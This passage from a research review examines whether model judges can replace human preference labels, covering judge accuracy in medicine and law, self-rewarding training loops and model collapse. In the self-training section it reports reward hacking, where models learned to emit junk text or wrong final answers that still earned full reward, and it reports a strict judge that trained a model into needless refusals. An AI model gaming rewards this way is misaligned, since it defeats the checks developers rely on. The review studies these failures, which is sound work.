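PRISM shows how much variation in people's preferences a single label leaves out. In its representative American sample, even the most popular model would be a person's first choice at most 45% of the time when shown with three others. Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting 100 people choose one model for everybody. When all 100 were men, everyone else tended to get a model they liked less. When all 100 were white, people who weren't white did worse, but the average rating across the population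 rose a little compared with a representative 100, so a developer who looked only at the average would have seen an improvement.

Neither team set out to test judge models, so the datasets don't give an error rate for model labels. They do record who preferred what, which a judge's verdict normally lacks. Where ten people have labeled the same prompt, a developer can see whether they split 9 to 1 or 5 to 5. A judge's soft label of 0.6 measures the judge's confidence and shouldn't be read as a 6 to 4 split among people. The personas in Korea suggest that confidence is a poor guide to how people divide.

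Zhang and colleagues found that the responses people choose from often leave out the kind some of them want, so those people can't express their preference. Some users who write "I'm struggling with a loss" want a reply that draws on their faith, and others don't. With ordinary sampling, sets of four responses from the same model included a traditional one only 15% of the time.

To fix this, the researchers asked one model for four responses at once "that represent diverse values". This raised the figure to 60%, although the prompt never mentioned tradition. They then tried to train Llama models toward each end of the two scales. When they used ordinary responses, even PRISM's responses from 21 different models, the fine-tuned models beat the originals only about as often as chance. When they used the more varied responses, the fine-tuned models won roughly 70–90% of the time.

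GPT-4o supplied the labels in all these runs, so human labels can't explain the difference. A model judge can apply a traditional preference fairly well when told to. On a test set that the researchers labeled by hand, it correctly picked the more traditional or more secular response 86% of the time. But a developer can't learn from the judge how many users have that preference, or which ones. That information came from the 15,000 people in the survey.

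Both datasets still leave out most of the world, including the village elders. PRISM's participants all spoke English, found the work through a crowdwork site and were disproportionately white, Western and educated. Community Alignment covers five countries, and its annotators came through a data-labeling platform.

### Being asked and being predicted

Even perfect predictions of people's preferences wouldn't give them a say in how an assistant is trained. Suppose a model could predict exactly which of two responses every Nigerian would choose, and a company used those predictions to train an assistant for Nigeria without consulting anyone there. Nigerians would have had no chance to reject both responses, argue with a neighbor, or say that the assistant shouldn't answer such questions at all. Countries still hold elections when polls are accurate, which is Coyne's point about authority.

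Asking people can also reveal factors that the original question left out. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* describes how the United States revised its rules for allocating donated kidneys. The old formula used time on the waiting list and the years of life a patient would probably gain. In public consultations, patients and others objected that this ignored urgency and could be unfair to older people. The revision took 20 years, and the new formula weighed ten factors. A model that predicted people's choices between outcomes of the old formula might never have revealed the missing factors.

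The argument is strong, but it does little to support the use of ordinary human labels. A crowdworker who picks between two responses under a company's instructions has little say over the assistant. Kirk and colleagues admit that participation in their own project "remains thin" and say that participation requires people to be heard as well as asked. If legitimacy is the goal, a developer would do better to give people a say in the constitution, or in which questions the assistant may answer, than to buy more labels.

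Those who favor predicting preferences reply that asking people often works badly. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* notes that polls cover few questions and depend on their wording, and that citizens' assemblies take so much time that well-resourced groups can dominate them. If a prediction comes closer to what people want than a rushed poll of whoever turned up, insisting on the poll may serve them worse.

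Predicting people's preferences can give them a say in choices they would otherwise never get to make. The best example is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues introduced in 2024 to help groups find common ground. Each participant writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts a number of group statements, perhaps 32. Nobody would want to rank that many by hand, so a second model predicts each person's ranking from their opinion, and a voting rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings. Participants then criticize the winning statement, and the system revises it. They endorsed the system's statements more than statements written by human mediators, and the simulated election contributed most to this result.

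But the Habermas Machine bases its predictions on what each participant has just written, and participants can reject the outcome. A judge model that labels preference pairs usually has neither safeguard. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) also starts by collecting people's choices between policy proposals, which models then extend. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation, which these two systems arguably do.

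Predictions without that fresh input do much worse. Jang and colleagues had groups of six personas debate for three rounds, and 35–50% of the personas changed sides. Persuasion may not explain these changes, because in five of the six models the groups ended up in nearly the same place when each persona saw only its own earlier statements. The researchers then built personas from the records of 498 real participants in a 2017 Korean poll about two nuclear reactors. These personas reproduced neither the panel's initial opinions nor how those opinions changed. This is a bad sign for the simulated debates that Leike proposed, though he wanted to train models on recorded deliberation, and Jang and colleagues only prompted theirs.

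Their figures also show that a survey of only two people would have been slightly more accurate, on average, than these predictions. Across the whole sample, the Korean personas missed the national result by an average of 31 points per question. If a researcher had instead asked two randomly chosen Koreans each question and used their answers to estimate the national split, the expected error would have been about 28 points. With 20 people, it would have been about 9.

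A model trained on a population's own answers should do much better than these personas, so the reply may well succeed in some cases. But *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* warns that a system like the Habermas Machine may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. They would then lose influence even though the voting rule counted everyone equally. A developer can only find out whether this is happening by asking those people how they would have ranked the drafts.

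## What happens on questions people have not written about or cannot judge?

Even a corpus that represented everyone fairly would give a judge model little guidance on some questions. They fall into four groups:

- events and norms newer than the judge's training data, such as last month's change to an airline's refund rules
- situations new to the world, such as one AI agent working for several people who want different things
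- judgments that specialists make every day but rarely write down, such as how much a missing detail should count against a diagnosis
- work too long or too difficult for the judge to check

A person would do better on some of these, but it depends a great deal on which person the developer would otherwise ask.

### Events and norms after the cutoff

A judge has no information about events after its training data ends unless someone provides it. Usually some document describes the event, though, and judges do much better when given the relevant document. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) had judges look for errors in other models' output and varied only what the judges were given. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant that had retrieved three passages replied that they didn't give the cost. A judge given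 only this reply found no error in three separate runs. When it was also given the passages, it found that one of them listed a cost of $100 to $300 per square foot.

On a larger test of whether claims match their source documents, three judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the source, where 0.5 is chance, and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. A judge that cost 10 to 17 times as much didn't make up for a missing source. None of this was about recent events, but a judge that lacks a document because the document is too new is in much the same position as one that wasn't given it. The judge also needs the right document. On news summaries, a plausible but wrong article raised false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free summary.

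A human labeler who hasn't read the new refund rules can't assess an answer about them any better than the judge can, so both need the relevant document for questions about events. People have an advantage with norms. Suppose that over a year, people come to find it rude to send an AI agent to a meeting in one's place. Those who attend the meetings will notice the change long before anyone writes an essay about it, while a judge that searches the web can find only the essays. This advantage depends on asking people recently, because human labels from three years ago would miss the change too.

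### One agent, two siblings

Suppose a brother and sister, Tom and Nadia, share an AI agent that organizes their father's care. Nadia tells the agent in confidence that she may take a job abroad. The next day, Tom asks it to review a two-year lease on a flat near their father. He can afford the flat only if Nadia pays half. Response A advises Tom to ask Nadia about her plans before he signs. Response B reviews the lease and doesn't mention her.

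People have written plenty about both norms in this case. Someone who hears a secret should keep it, and someone who works for you shouldn't let you make an expensive mistake. People have also written about what makes each norm stronger or weaker, such as how much Tom could lose, how likely Nadia is to go, and whether a hint would give her away.

As with the airline miles, though, the familiar comparisons lead to different answers. A mutual friend might hint at the secret, a doctor who treats both siblings would say nothing, and a lawyer who represents both would usually have to warn them at the start that neither can keep such a secret from the other.

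Suppose A is 8 points better than B at protecting Tom's money and 5 points worse at protecting Nadia's secret. If a judge gives these considerations weights a and b, it should prefer A when 8a > 5b, or a > 0.625b. We can tell from human writing that both weights are positive. This doesn't settle whether A or B is better, but it does rule out a Response C that tells Tom the name of Nadia's new employer, because C protects his money no better than A does and reveals more.

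So a judge's labels in new situations should be fairly reliable when one response is at least as good as the other in every respect. When each response is better in some respects, the label depends on how the judge weighs those respects against each other. The judge may just favor the response that does better on the most prominent consideration, as the methods that Canavan and colleagues tested often did.

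Young expects human labels to remain necessary in such cases. They wouldn't settle the weighting either, because a crowdworker would also have to make one up, but labels from twenty people would at least show how many preferred each answer.

Model judges may hide such a split. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar exam, all with the official grading rules and a reference answer. The rules require graders to consider both the conclusion and the reasoning, but don't specify how much to deduct when a candidate reaches the right conclusion without citing the section of law that decides the case.

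On answers like that, two examiners gave 6 to 8 points out of 10 and the third gave 1 or 2. Twenty-two of the models gave scores in or near the first two examiners' range, and none consistently scored like the third. On the ten answers where the rules were clear, all 29 graders gave similar scores.

One strict examiner and a handful of answers don't show that models miss minority views in general. But the example gives another reason, besides shared errors, to be wary of agreement among judges. Three leading models agreed with one another at 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, while the examiners agreed at 0.36. The models look more reliable largely because they all filled the gap in the rules the same way.

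*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) argues that when people disagree for principled reasons, there may be no single correct label to test a judge against. It found that the usual tests can select a judge that performs as much as 34% worse than one chosen by other methods. For the lease, Nadia and Tom are the right people to set the weights, and they could agree in advance on how the agent should treat secrets.

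### Judgments that experts rarely write down

A published grading rubric records only part of what a specialist looks for. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) gave models the rubrics that physicians had used to score answers to medical cases. The table shows how often the best of three frontier models (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) agreed with the physicians' scores, and how often physicians agreed with each other.

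| Task | Best model | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching cases | 82% | 77% |
| Emergency room cases | 91% | 88% |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | 68% | 67% |
| Diagnostic puzzles from a medical journal | 87% | 92% |
| Decisions about managing a patient | 84% | 95% |

Picking the best model for each task after seeing the results overstates how well the models perform. On the landmark cases, Gemini reached 68%, but GPT-5 and Claude reached only about 30%. Claude was the harshest of the three on the journal puzzles and the most lenient on the emergency room cases, so a developer couldn't correct its scores by a fixed amount.

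The physicians had never fully written down their standard, but a model could easily learn much of it from a small number of scored cases. Buckley and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a much smaller model, on between 2 and 46 scored cases per task, and its agreement with physicians rose by 4 to 15 percentage points. On the landmark cases, training on 93 scored answers to two cases raised agreement from 46% to 61%. Putting scored examples in the prompt didn't work reliably, and on the teaching cases it lowered agreement from 76% to 67%. Lambert thinks developers needn't train their own judge except for work that depends on a lot of private information, and these results fit that exception.

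Language models agree only partly with physicians about which answers to doctors' real questions are better. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 physicians compare answers from three general-purpose models and OpenEvidence, a specialized clinical tool. The three models then judged the same pairs. They generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, but not on how the other three ranked.

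Four systems make six pairs, and the reported rank correlations imply that Gemini 3.1 Pro put about 4.4 of the six in the physicians' order, averaged over five criteria. Claude Opus 4.8 managed 3.8, and GPT-5.5, which strongly favored its own answers, only 2.4. Guessing would give 3, and pooling the three judges gave 2.8. Two of the systems were nearly tied in the physicians' view of accuracy, so some of these errors may be noise. (OpenEvidence also sent out the surveys, and about half of the physicians had accounts with it, though those without accounts preferred it too.)

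Model judges can also be too lenient. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians independently assessed 50 answers to questions that left out relevant facts. The stricter clinician thought 52% handled the uncertainty appropriately. All four model judges accepted 14 to 32 percentage points more.

On research, the newest model judges seem to agree with experts about as well as another expert would. Three experts scored 72 research ideas for *InsightPro* (2026), and their scores correlated with each other at 0.57. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59, while those of Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, correlated at only 0.43. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts on 68% of comparisons between research reports, while experts agreed with each other on 58%, though there were only ten pairs of reports.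 *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) also found that its judges agreed with five experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

Matching experts who agree this weakly is a fairly undemanding standard. If each expert's score is a shared view plus independent noise, a judge that matched the shared view exactly would correlate with each expert at the square root of 0.57, or about 0.75. The experts disagreed most about whether an idea was sound, which is the quality a developer would most want to get right.

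Specialists still do better than model judges on some of this work, but the gap varies widely. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found correlations between judges and experts from 0.40 to 0.94 across 13 studies, with a median of 0.69. The low figures came mainly from open-ended counseling and from clinical text graded on several dimensions. Another review, *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), found that on complex clinical reasoning, models agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends testing a judge against physicians separately for each criterion, since a judge that is good at spotting missing facts may be bad at assessing safety.

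### Questions the judge can't answer

Some questions have a right answer that the judge can't find. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on this using 160 business and finance questions, which professionals wrote from scratch at about an hour each, and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions. Six models answered the questions, and experts marked each answer right or wrong. Five of the models then judged pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

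The researchers split the questions by whether the judge itself had answered them correctly. They measured the judge's agreement with the experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If a judge never declares a tie, a kappa of 0.30 on such pairs means it chose the right answer about 65% of the time.

| Judge | Could answer, no reference | Couldn't answer, no reference | Couldn't answer, its own answer as reference | Couldn't answer, human-written reference |
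|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Every judge did much worse on questions it couldn't answer, but giving it a correct reference answer removed most or all of the difference. With reference answers, even the small Qwen model did better on its hard questions than GPT-4o did on its own hard questions without them.

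The correctness of the reference mattered more than whether a person wrote it. On questions GPT-4o could answer, the judges' kappa averaged 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that experts had verified. It fell to 0.21 with subtly wrong references, below the 0.46 the judges reached with no reference. Someone therefore has to check the references. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed the GPT-4 answers that MT-Bench supplies as references for its 40 mathematics and reasoning questions, and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

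These judges date from 2024, and current models could probably answer many more of the questions. The same weakness should then appear on harder questions. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) gives some support for this, citing a 2026 finding that judges without a reference tend to accept wrong answers.

The experiment doesn't show that an unaided expert would beat an unaided judge, because the experts had the reference answers while marking. A reference helps people too. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the researchers, neither with specialist training in law, graded answers to legal questions. They had the official answers and the relevant documents, and their grades agreed with a kappa of 0.88.

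References also suit only some questions. Kumar and colleagues found that giving a judge the news article raised its precision, but adding a correct summary as a reference removed 82% of that gain. An article can have many acceptable summaries, and the judge presumably treated differences from the reference as errors. Most preference pairs are closer to summaries than to finance problems, because their prompts also have many acceptable answers.

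### When people can't judge either

Defenders of model judges usually reply that people also fail on work beyond their skill. A crowdworker who can't do the accounting is no better able than GPT-4o to tell which of two confidently worded answers is right, and may lose patience with a long one.

Crowdworkers can do badly even on work that looks easy. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares crowdworkers' ratings of summaries with experts' ratings. On a scale where 0 is chance, agreement between the two groups was 0.02 on coherence, 0.06 on relevance and −0.35 on consistency. Two model judges agreed with the experts much more than the crowdworkers did on all three, by between 0.41 and 0.99. On fluency, the crowdworkers and both models all did worse than chance. The crowdworkers' most common score was 4 on every criterion. Reading a summary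 takes little special skill, so they may have lacked care or clear instructions more than ability.

The reply is right about crowdworkers. A developer who can't afford accountants or physicians should often prefer a good judge model to crowdworkers on this kind of work. But the judge's labels can still be wrong. If neither the judge nor the available people can identify the right answer, the developer needs another way to find it.

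### Tests, proofs and answer keys

For some tasks, a developer can check the outcome instead of asking for anyone's opinion. A program can run code against tests. A proof checker can confirm that every step of a formal proof follows from earlier steps, even if the proof is too long for anybody to read. The result becomes a reward, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. Such checks are a third source of feedback, alongside people and judge models, and they don't depend on what the corpus says about similar work.

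In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) compared grading by an answer key with grading by model judges in 814 training runs. They trained small models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. Lenient judges accepted so many wrong answers that the models learned never to abstain, so the researchers made the judges stricter.

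One strict judge accepted only answers to which it gave more than a 98% chance of being correct. It gave "Rome", as the capital of the Roman Republic, a 96% chance. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 12 training questions about the capitals of states that no longer exist, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training with this judge, Llama refused to name 98% of the former capitals it could name before training, none of which had appeared in the training questions. When trained with the answer key instead, it refused 2%.

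When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama named 94% of the capitals correctly, so it hadn't forgotten them. Its overall accuracy and abstention rate didn't reveal the problem, and a majority vote of five judges caused the same loss because the judges were uncertain about the same questions. This is worrying for topics that people have rarely written about, because a judge's mild uncertainty about one kind of question can lead a trained model to refuse to answer it.

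Answer keys also have limits. In one setting, four of six runs with the key produced a model that answered "I don't know" to every question. Models also learned very little from the key that carried over to new questions. Across the graders given the answers, having them added about one corrected answer per hundred.

Checks can also guide a model as it revises its work. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise answers that met 84% of the checkable requirements in the instructions, such as a word limit. The revised answers met 90% when the model was given an exact list of the requirements it had failed, 87% when it was only told to revise, and 70% when it was given feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the task.

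Checks cannot settle what people should want, though. In Yue and Vance's experiment, the answer key determined which answers were right, but the researchers chose the reward of 0.5 for "I don't know". With that reward, a model gains by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a reward of 0.9, the threshold would be 90%. Someone preparing for a pub quiz might prefer the first setting, and a pharmacist checking a dose might prefer the second.

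Code and proofs raise the same problem. Two programs can pass every test when only one is easy to maintain, and two valid proofs can differ in whether a reader learns anything from them. Tests also cover only what somebody thought to test, and a proof checker confirms the theorem as written, which may not be what its author meant. In the siblings' case, a program could check the agent's rent calculations, but Tom and Nadia would still have to decide what the agent may tell each of them.

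## What happens when models train on model judgments for many rounds?

A developer can train an assistant on a judge model's labels, use that assistant to write and judge the next round of responses, and repeat. Unlike a fixed answer key, the judge can therefore change from one round to the next. Each round starts from the results of the last, so both improvements and errors can build up.

### Self-rewarding models

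Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran the best-known version of this loop. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and on 1,630 examples of judging, which they had checked against human rankings. Each round then had four steps:

1. A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts.
2. The model in training wrote four responses to each prompt.
3. The same model scored each response out of 5, three times over, and the researchers averaged the scores.
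4. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses became a preference pair, and the model trained on the pairs with DPO.

On AlpacaEval 2, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. In a blind comparison of responses to 50 prompts, the researchers also preferred the later versions.

The model also became a slightly better judge. Its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7% over the two rounds. But the human-checked examples had already raised it from 65.1% to 78.7%, so most of the improvement came from those examples.

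The win rates probably overstate the improvement, because the average response more than doubled in length and the win rates are not adjusted for length. The model improved little at mathematics and reasoning, and its score on a set of factual questions fell from 35.5% to 31.9%.

### Where the gains slow down

Later researchers ran the same loop for longer on smaller models. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) used Llama 3 8B and chose shorter responses when scores were close. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.1 8B in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length in the last two columns.

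| Self-judged rounds | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 25.5% | 8.7% |
| 1 | 15.4% | 26.9% | 13.3% |
| 2 | 20.4% | 30.4% | 17.0% |
| 3 | not tested | 34.9% | 17.5% |
| 4 | not tested | 35.5% | 19.9% |

The fourth round added 0.6 points in one experiment and 2.4 in the other. On Arena-Hard, a test with harder questions, both models scored slightly lower after the fourth round than after the third, though the drops were within the margin of error. Language models also graded all of these results. Gains seem to slow, much as they did when developers bought more synthetic data, but four rounds are too few to establish a ceiling.

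*ImProver 2* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a model that trained on preferences between its own rewrites of mathematical proofs. Most of the improvement came in the first two or three rounds, and later rounds brought no gain or made the model worse. The paper attributes this to the model having already learned the most common useful rewrites, which left few new ones for later rounds.

For chat, Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the response pairs. DPO learns from the difference between two responses, so when they are nearly the same, the push toward the preferred one and the push away from the rejected one almost cancel. Over four rounds, the gap between GPT-4o mini's scores for the preferred and rejected responses shrank to a ninth of its original size.

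To fix this, they took rejected responses from the original model whenever those scored lower, and looked for better preferred responses from a temporary model trained one step ahead. Two rounds of this used about as much computation as four ordinary rounds and reached 27.9% instead of 19.9%. For Llama 3.1 70B the gain was smaller, from 35.6% to 38.7%.

This restores the contrast between responses, but the model still learns from its own judgments of quality. Both the ordinary method and the researchers' method did better with a separate 13-billion-parameter judge, so self-judging had also been limiting the models.

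*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* tried to improve the judge during the loop. The model compared pairs of its own judgments, picked the better one, and trained on that choice. This raised the final win rate from 35.5% to 39.4%. But the model picked the judgment that gave the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The judge's average score for the original model's responses rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish good responses from better ones. Its agreement with human rankings improved at first, but the improvement didn't last into later rounds.

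### Rewarding agreement

In the simplest version of sharpening, the reward is the logarithm of the model's own probability for a response. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that the effect of a poor starting model, meaning an unsure one, then fades exponentially over the rounds. Under ideal training with a penalty strength of 1, each round squares the probabilities of the responses and rescales them, so the model increasingly favors the answer that started ahead, even if it is wrong. For example, a model that splits 60–40 between two answers moves to 69–31, then 84–16, then 96–4.

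In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested a related reward on mathematics. The model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, answered each problem 32 times and was rewarded for each answer that matched the most common one. At its best, this training roughly doubled the model's accuracy on new problems. On two of three training sets, it worked about as well as training with the correct answers.

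On the third and hardest set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. The reward jumped at the same time because the model had learned an easier way to make its answers match, which was to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every problem.

A 3-billion-parameter model in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) kept its reasoning but also gave wrong final answers that earned full reward. It correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then answered 0. It also answered 0 when asked for the maximum speed of a wheel.

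A judge that reads whole responses would probably reject an answer of 0 to a question about sugar, so preference training is less likely to fail this badly. A milder failure is more plausible, in which the assistant settles on a tone and structure that its judge always rates highly, and this would be harder to notice. Shafayat and colleagues could use a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop training, but there is no answer key for checking whether an assistant overuses one tone.

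Several models can judge better than one. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) finds that self-rewarding gives too much reward to confident mistakes, and that combining rewards from different models brought performance to within 3.6% of training with correct answers. Combining models works only when they make different mistakes, and the panel of nine judges that was worth about two votes suggests that they often make the same ones.

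Even an outside check doesn't guarantee stability. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) reports that Qwen 2.5 models improved and then collapsed when they trained on their own programs, even though an automatic grader supplied the rewards. The experiments covered only one model family. They also used a basic training algorithm without a common stabilizing feature, so better training might have prevented the collapse. As of October 2026, researchers still hadn't settled when training without labels works, according to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026).

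### How quickly does variety disappear?

Two simple calculations show how a loop can lose variety, one through chance and the other through selection. Suppose we can measure the warmth of a response as a single number, and that the warmth of a model's responses follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1.

In the first loop, we draw 100 responses, fit a new normal distribution to them, replace the old one with it, and repeat, with no judging at any step. Each fitted variance is on average only 99/100 of the variance of the distribution the responses came from, because we measure the spread around the sample's own average, which fits the sample more closely than the true average does. After 50 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99^50, or about 61% of the original. A typical run keeps only about 37%; a few runs with unusually high variance pull up the average.

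We could correct for this by dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance, which keeps the expected variance at 1. But *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that the variance still shrinks to zero in every run. This takes roughly as many rounds as there are samples in each round, so the shrinkage would hardly matter with millions of samples.

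In the second loop, a judge always prefers the warmer response. We draw two responses, keep the warmer one, repeat this many times, and fit a new normal distribution to the responses we kept. The larger of two draws from a standard normal distribution has a mean of 1/√π (about 0.56) and a mean square of 1, so its variance is 1 − 1/π (about 0.68). After five rounds, about 15% of the original variance is left (0.68^5), and drawing more samples doesn't prevent this loss.

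| Rounds | Variance left, chance only | Variance left, keeping the warmer of two | Total rise in average warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 68% | 0.56 |
| 2 | 98% | 46% | 1.03 |
| 3 | 97% | 32% | 1.41 |
| 5 | 95% | 15% | 1.99 |
| 50 | 61% | almost none | 3.24 |

The last column applies to the second loop and is in units of the original standard deviation. Each round adds less because there is less variation left to select from, and the total can never exceed 3.24. This may partly explain why gains slow in real self-rewarding loops.

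Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. If in each round a judge picks from several outputs according to the Bradley–Terry rule and the next model trains only on the winners, the average reward approaches the highest level the original model could reach, and the variance of the reward falls to zero.

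They also show that when the judge has very many outputs to choose from, t rounds are equivalent to one round of RLHF with a penalty strength of 1/t. Ten rounds would therefore be equivalent to one round with a penalty strength of 0.1. At that strength, labels that favor jargon 54.4% of the time raise an assistant's use of it from 50% to about 85%, though none of the ten rounds would look drastic on its own.

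These calculations leave out a lot. Real responses vary in many ways, and selecting for warmth reduces other kinds of variety only to the extent that they correlate with warmth. Developers also add new prompts, penalize large changes to the model, and stop after a few rounds. Some of the reduction in variety is intended, since the purpose of the training is to remove dangerous or useless responses.

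Rare words and rare kinds of answers are the most likely to disappear over many rounds. According to a formula from Suresh and colleagues, a word that appears once in a large corpus has about a 16% chance of surviving ten rounds of resampling, while a word that appears 20 times has a 97% chance. If a model has learned to write a kind of answer that few people want, such as a religious reply to someone who is grieving, that answer is vulnerable in much the same way as the rare word. A judge that scores it slightly lower would make it disappear faster.

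### Model collapse and the replies

In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to a problem known as model collapse. They trained each model only on the previous model's output, and rare material from the original data disappeared over the rounds.

The main reply to concerns about model collapse is that developers keep their old data. According to *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), error grows with every round if new synthetic data replaces the old data, but levels off if real and synthetic data accumulate.

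Estimating an average shows why. Suppose that each round adds a batch of the same size, starting with a real one, and that the spread within a batch stays fixed. If each batch replaces the last, every round adds a full helping of random error, so after ten rounds the expected squared error is ten times what it was after one. If the batches accumulate, the tenth is only a tenth of the data. Its random error moves the average by a tenth as much, which adds a hundredth as much squared error. The total is then

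1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100 ≈ 1.55

times the original error. It never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds follow.

Making each batch larger than the last also helps. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) calculates that if batches double in size each round, the error never exceeds twice that of using only real data, even when old batches are discarded. But doubling soon makes the batches too expensive.

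Researchers still disagree about how much real data is enough. *Position* (2025), a paper about what "model collapse" means, describes one group that expects serious damage unless almost none of the data is synthetic. Other results suggest that error stays bounded even when the human share of accumulating data approaches zero. Both could be right, because a bounded error can still be much larger than the error from real data alone.

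Filtering is another defense. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Model Collapse* that scaling up with synthesized data requires verification. Lambert likewise associates collapse mostly with models that train on their own unfiltered, repetitive output, and thinks that human data, a variety of teacher models, deduplication and strong filters largely prevent it. Lambert also thinks that frontier labs can and should use synthetic data at scale.

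The replies are convincing about random error, and few developers would run the loop that causes outright collapse. They are less reassuring about preference labels. Keeping old web pages in the corpus preserves rare words and facts, but it doesn't stop a judge from rewarding jargon in every new pair. To prevent that, the real data has to include preferences. Ferbach and colleagues prove that mixing reference data into every round keeps the model within a bounded distance of that data while the average reward still rises above its starting level. But the reward still comes from the judge and reflects any bias it has. A filter has the same weakness if its underlying model shares the judge's biases.

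### Models that train on each other's output

Few models today train only on their own outputs. A new model may train on web pages that a competitor's model wrote and on labels from a third company's judge model. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) studied this in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, using a mathematical model and experiments on language models. They found that models can learn things missing from their own training data, but that their performance on shared tasks also becomes more alike.

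Their mathematical model shows how both effects can happen together. Suppose several companies each start with private data and then, in every update, mix that data with a shared pool that all their models contribute to. If the pool makes up half of each update and the datasets are otherwise comparable, the expected difference between any two models falls to half its original size. Each model moves toward the group's average, which contains information from every company's private data. The difference doesn't vanish, because each company keeps reusing its own data.

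Training on each other's output may partly explain why judges from different companies make similar mistakes and why models from many developers lean secular in English. But the models also train on much of the same web text and have similar post-training goals, and no experiment has separated these causes.

The loop is harder to correct when an outside judge learned from the same pool as the model in training, because the judge may favor the same responses. If the judge is closely related to that model, its labels may also pass on unrelated traits, as in subliminal learning.

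### When "human" labels come from models

Some of the human preference data meant to provide a check from outside the training loop may also come from models. Crowdworkers paid by the task can finish sooner by pasting their work into a chatbot. A detector might flag a chatbot's written explanation, but it has no text to examine when the worker only submits a choice between A and B.

Judge models would look better than they are if some of the "human" labels they were compared against came from chatbots. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 70% of pairs, but 30% of the "human" labels come from a chatbot that agrees with the judge 90% of the time. The measured agreement rate would be 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 90%, or 76%. A developer might take the extra six points as evidence that the judge can replace human labelers.

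Model labels can also be mistaken for human ones without any cheating. Wang and colleagues drew training examples for their judge from UltraFeedback, keeping the cases where GPT-4o's ranking matched what they call "the original human ratings". But GPT-4 had supplied those ratings, so the check compared one OpenAI model with another.

Preferences collected from websites have a similar problem. Vu and colleagues cite an estimate that models now write up to 40% of the content on popular sites such as Quora. A dataset of forum answers ranked by votes, like the Reddit comments in SHP, would contain many machine-written answers if collected today, and nobody knows how many of the voters are people.

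Labels from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 are much less likely to have this problem. But they record what people thought of much weaker models' responses, and they can't show how people's expectations have changed since.

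## Where are human judgments still needed, and how many?

A developer can get a check from outside the training loop without having people label every pair. People can write the judge's principles, label selected pairs, check the judge's verdicts on a random sample, or evaluate the finished assistant, and each of these catches different failures.

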